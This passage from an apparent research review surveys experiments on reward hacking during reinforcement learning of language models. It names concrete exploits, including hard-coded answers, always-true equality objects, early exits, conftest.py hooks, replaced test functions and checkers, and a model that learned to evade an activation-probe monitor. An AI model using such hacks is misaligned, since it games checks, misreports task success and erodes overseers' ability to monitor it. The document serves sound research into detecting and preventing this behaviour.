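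Deng and colleagues used the same loophole and added another, in which the prompt showed some test cases and a solution could pass by satisfying only those. At first, most solutions that passed this way were mistaken attempts to solve the problem. Clear hard-coding was much rarer but came to dominate, probably because it works on almost any problem with visible answers, while a particular mistake helps on only one. Hacking also tended to start sooner when the model made more attempts per problem, as the formula would suggest.

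### Can a hack be too rare to spread?

Prime Intellect, a company that sells RL tools, planted an arbitrary hack so that it could control how common the hack was at the start. In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a model with one billion parameters wrote stories about an ancient forest and received extra reward for including a particular word that was not in the prompt. Each row of the table is a separate run of 100 steps.

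| Rewarded word | Share of stories with the word before RL | Steps until half the stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Prime Intellect overstates its results when it concludes that no hack is too rare to spread, and that rare ones only spread more slowly. All six starting rates are multiples of one in 640, so "Tuesday" probably appeared once in a sample of 640 stories, and its true rate could easily be several times higher or lower. At 128 stories per step, a word that appeared in one in a million stories would have had only about a 1% chance of appearing during the whole run. Prime Intellect does say that the starting probability must be above zero.

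The experiment is good evidence that RL can amplify something the model could already do. The model already knew all of these words, so the experiment can't show that RL creates anything new.

### Telling models about the hacks

Researchers can separate knowing a hack from using it by teaching a model about the hack before RL begins. Golechha and colleagues did this with the open models Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (20 and 120 billion). The tasks were hard contest problems, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them. The three hacks that worked were always-equal objects, early exits and `conftest.py` files.

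In one setting, the prompt described the hacks and asked the models not to use them. In another, the prompt didn't mention the hacks, but the models had first gone through synthetic document training, which is further training on machine-written articles that describe a fact or trick. The roughly 70,000 documents included fake news stories, blog posts and research papers. A configuration error also produced a combination of the two settings.

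| Source of information about the hacks | Olmo 3 (both sizes) | GPT-OSS (both sizes) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | learned to hack in most runs | learned to hack in most runs |
| Documents | learned to hack | did not learn to hack |
| Prompt and documents | learned to hack | learned to hack |

The documents taught the models about the hacks. When asked general questions about reward hacking, models trained on the documents mentioned the specific hacks 25% to 30% of the time, compared with 0% to 7% for models without that training. But before RL, the trained models rarely used the hacks unless the prompt encouraged it. Models that had neither been trained on the documents nor given a description of the hacks in the prompt never hacked in that test.

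GPT-OSS didn't learn to hack in the documents-only setting, apparently because it didn't explore enough. Both GPT-OSS models were capable of hacking, since they learned to do it when the prompt supplied the same information. Even in the Olmo runs, the researchers had to sample more attempts per problem and loosen a limit on how much one update can raise the probability of an unlikely action. So a model can learn about a hack from training text and still not try it.

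Hu and colleagues' experiments involved the same three hacks, and the two Qwen models also hard-coded test answers, so knowing about some hacks evidently doesn't stop a model from using others.

### Hacks copied from another model's answers

Before RL, developers often train a model on a stronger model's answers, a step called distillation. They usually keep only the answers that pass the tests, but these can include successful hacks.

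In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to those hacks, using an arithmetic game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model could edit both the file with the problem and the file that checked the answer. Of eight models that went straight to RL, only two learned to hack, and the other six got better at the game.

The researchers then trained the resistant models on about 15,600 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini. Fewer than 200 of these (about 1.2%) contained hacks. After this step, RL drove hacking rates in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B to peaks of 80% to 90%. Llama 3.1 8B still didn't hack, and some smaller models hacked less than 20% of the time.

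The two models also used different hacks. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen o4-mini's answers, almost always replaced the check with one that returned true, as o4-mini had sometimes done. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to hack through RL alone, always changed the problem. Given the numbers 2, 3 and 5 and a target of 24, it could write `2 + 3 + 5` and change the target to 10. The models differ in size, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it suggests that examples can determine which hack a model uses as well as how often it hacks.

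A model could also learn a hack that another model discovered, if that model's answers ended up in the training data.

### Training without hints

Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b found many hacks, including replacing the shell, when the only help Yudelson and Ivanov gave them was the order of the tasks. According to their post, Anthropic reportedly found it very hard to get Claude to discover hacks without documents or hints.

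Success with GPT-OSS 120b is surprising because the same model didn't learn to hack from documents alone in the UK experiments. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Golechha and colleagues' tasks allowed three particular hacks. Yudelson and Ivanov's also allowed simpler ones, such as overwriting test files or reading the expected output, so the model was more likely to come across a hack that worked.

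The trained models carried hacking over to new tasks, but unevenly. On one unfamiliar task, which involved getting more processors than allowed to speed up a calculation, GPT-OSS mainly calculated results in advance to reuse while the timer ran, a hack the researchers hadn't expected. On other tasks, the models tried the first exploit they thought of and then stopped, even when it didn't work. In a maze task, they seldom searched the files for the scoring function, though they exploited it the few times they found it.

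Yudelson and Ivanov think their models learned a set of hacks and a mild preference for using them. They also slightly penalized long answers, which might have discouraged the models from searching further.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, had much less success with RL. It trained Qwen 3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters on its coding problems, which cover 26 types of exploit. Each problem included a hint, disguised as a specification, log or error message, from which the model could work out the exploit. EleutherAI tried many training settings, but the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. Some apparent hacks were honest but faulty solutions that a weak grader had accepted.

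Yet the smaller Qwen3-4B learned to replace `run_tests()` within 100 steps. One difference is that the same few lines worked on every LeetCode problem, so each success made the model more likely to hack the other problems. EleutherAI's problems divided the rewards among 26 exploits, so a model that discovered one would still have to discover the rest.

Hacking also depends on how inclined a model is to use the exploits it can find. EleutherAI fine-tuned two larger models, GPT-OSS 20b and Qwen 3 32B, on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on 13 others. When the prompt asked for exploits, both models found about 35% of the new ones. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of the problems, while Qwen exploited fewer than 5%.

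### Estimating hacks too rare to see

Direct sampling becomes expensive when a hack occurs once in a million attempts. In another study, EleutherAI tried to estimate such rates by making the hacks artificially common and then correcting for that. It proceeded as follows:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on hacked solutions without any written reasoning.
2. Let the copy reason about problems, and keep the opening words of reasoning that leads to a hack.
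3. Give those openings to the original model and let it finish.
4. Count the hacks, but give each one less weight if the original model would seldom have written that opening itself.

The estimate for one problem is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} E_i\,\frac{P(y_i)}{Q(y_i)}$$

Here $m$ is the number of attempts and $y_i$ is the opening used in attempt $i$. $E_i$ is 1 if the attempt ends in a hack and 0 otherwise. $P$ is the probability that the original model writes the opening, and $Q$ is the probability that the copy does. If the copy writes an opening 1,000 times as often as the original, a hack that follows it counts as a thousandth of a hack.

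EleutherAI tested the method on GPT-OSS 20b while fine-tuning it on other exploits. At the first checkpoint, the method estimated an exploit rate of about three in a billion, while direct sampling gave about three in 10,000. Early estimates were 100 to 100,000 times too low. The trend in these estimates predicted which exploits would later become common, but EleutherAI warns that this test was easy because it mostly required distinguishing a model trained to hack from models trained on other material.

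The estimates were low because the borrowed openings mentioned exploiting the grader, while the reasoning before most early hacks did not. At one early checkpoint, 62.5% of 56 hacks had no words like "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass" in their reasoning. At a later checkpoint, only 16.7% of 192 hacks lacked such words. Hacks looked accidental at first and increasingly deliberate later in training.

That sequence may not hold in RL, because the experiment used fine-tuning. A hack also isn't necessarily accidental just because the model's written reasoning doesn't mention it. Golechha and colleagues found that models sometimes reasoned about an honest solution and then submitted a hack. This seemed to happen more often when training included a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

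o3 searched the call stack for the expected answer. GPT-OSS 20b didn't use that type of exploit, or three others, at any of the first three checkpoints EleutherAI sampled. Exploits of this kind generally took more steps than the ones that appeared early. A model of that size, at least, doesn't seem to search the stack often by chance.

### Amplification, discovery or persistence

RL may amplify tricks that the model already uses occasionally, lead it to discover new ones, or make it more persistent, so that it looks for them. These results fit all three explanations, and more than one can be true of the same run.

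The experiments most clearly support amplification, in which training makes an existing behaviour more common. Qwen3-4B's hack and the word "Tuesday" both began at low but measurable rates and then spread. After document training, the Olmo models similarly used the hacks very rarely until RL rewarded them. But a measurable starting rate doesn't show where the behaviour came from.

It is harder to prove that a model discovered a hack during RL, because RL can only reward behaviour the model already had some chance of producing. Whether a hack counts as a discovery depends on whether the model already had a recognisable version of it or only the parts. GPT-OSS's replacement of bash looks more like a new combination of parts, though how often the model did this before training is unknown.

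The best evidence that RL can find an exploit without a text to copy comes from an experiment with a monitor. Wong and colleagues penalised Qwen3-4B whenever a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, flagged a response as a hack. At first, the model used hacks that the probe already missed. Later, its internal activity changed so that the probe missed hacks it would have caught in the original model. No human text could have demonstrated this change, because it doesn't require any change to the submitted code. Since the model learned to evade a monitor rather than a test suite, the experiment shows only that RL can make this kind of discovery.

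Comparisons of models before and after RL provide some support for persistence, or at least for a general change in behaviour. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested four pairs of open models, including DeepSeek's V3 and R1. In every pair, the model with RL training for reasoning exploited flawed tasks more often, with relative increases ranging from 32% to 170% (56% for DeepSeek).

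After RL, hacking rose by an average of 301% on coding tasks and 43% on other tasks, such as reaching a sales quota by logging invalid sales. RL may have reinforced particular coding hacks, but the increase on other tasks suggests a broader effect. Greater ability also plays a part, since before RL some of the models couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to hack them. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the rise comes from reinforced exploits and how much from the general style of reasoning that RL teaches.

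In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played a series of text games and remembered the earlier ones. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often needed several games to find a hack, and after using it once they almost always used it again. They found these hacks by trying things during the task, without further training. Kimi K2.5 and Qwen 3.6 never hacked in that setup.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a possible intermediate stage. The researchers questioned models during RL to measure how much they had learned about what the grader rewarded and how to exploit it. The resulting score rose about 40 steps before the hacking rate did, and it predicted later hacking even when the current rate was low. So a model can learn a particular grader's weaknesses during RL before it exploits them much. This would also fit METR's finding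 that o3 hacked far more often on tasks where it could see the scoring code.

Persistence doesn't explain everything. Yudelson and Ivanov's models often gave up after one idea in unfamiliar tasks, but they should have kept looking for weaknesses if persistence were the main thing RL taught. Amplification is probably enough to explain simple hacks such as hard-coding, but for hacks with several steps, RL may have to both teach the model to keep trying and reward the first combination that works.

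### Earlier RL in the same models

OpenAI and Moonshot had already trained GPT-OSS and Kimi K2.5 with RL, so a hack that seems to emerge without hints may be one that this earlier training rewarded. Neither company has published logs that would rule this out.

Earlier RL could also hide a hack. If a developer had penalised `exit(0)`, the finished model might use it less often than the pretrained model did, and new RL could bring it back. Something similar might explain why GPT-OSS failed to learn from documents alone, though nothing in the results shows this.

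The Olmo runs provide cleaner evidence because, for the document experiments, Golechha and colleagues started from versions of Olmo 3 that had not yet been through any RL. But the models received information about the hacks in all three settings, so we can't tell from those runs what Olmo would have found on its own.

A better test would start with a model that has never been through RL, give it no hints, and sample it at least hundreds of thousands of times before training. If a hack was missing from that sample and appeared later, researchers could use the training logs to find which simpler behaviour came before it. Repeating the test on a model that has had the developer's usual RL would measure how much that RL contributed.

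### Searching the training text itself

Even that test wouldn't show whether a hack came from a particular text. Researchers need the training data to find that out, and most developers keep it private. Olmo 3's developers, however, have published the data and methods for every stage of training, along with checkpoints from each stage.

A researcher could search this collection for tricks such as classes whose `__eq__` method always returns true, or hooks that change a test's outcome. Most matches would be legitimate code, so the researcher would also need to look for text that describes using the trick against a grader. Finding such a text would show that Olmo could have learned the hack from it. To test whether these texts affect a model's behavior, the researcher could train one small model with them and another without them, then compare how often each tried the hack.

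A search for earlier work found no one who has looked for hacks in open training data in this way. Failing to find a precedent in the training data would also mean more with Olmo than with other models, because Olmo's whole collection is available. Such a search could still miss a hack described in unusual words or written in another programming language.

Researchers could also search the later training data for hacks. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that the reasoning version of Olmo 3 learned from answers by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, two models that exploited flawed tasks more often than their predecessors. Counting the hacks in those answers would show whether they make up anything like the 1.2% that was enough to change the Qwen models in the arithmetic game.

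### Published hacks become training text

Since 2025, researchers have published a great deal of material about hacking that new models could be trained on. METR published o3's code and explanations. EleutherAI's list describes how each exploit works, including the early exit and the stack search. Golechha and colleagues released their environments and the documents they wrote to teach models three hacks. Copies and discussions of this material can enter later pretraining data even if developers exclude the original pages.

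A reader of Yudelson and Ivanov's post suggested that models that start to hack in RL may already be taking on a role they know from their training text, since newer text contains many accounts of coding agents that cheat on tests. The reader thought this unlikely for GPT-OSS but possible for Kimi K2.5, which is newer.

Yudelson and Ivanov kept the full code of their environments private because they worry that AI companies might train on public environments without checking them. But their post lists the hacks, including replacing bash, and could itself end up in training data. Models trained only on text collected before 2025 are therefore better for testing whether RL can discover these hacks independently.
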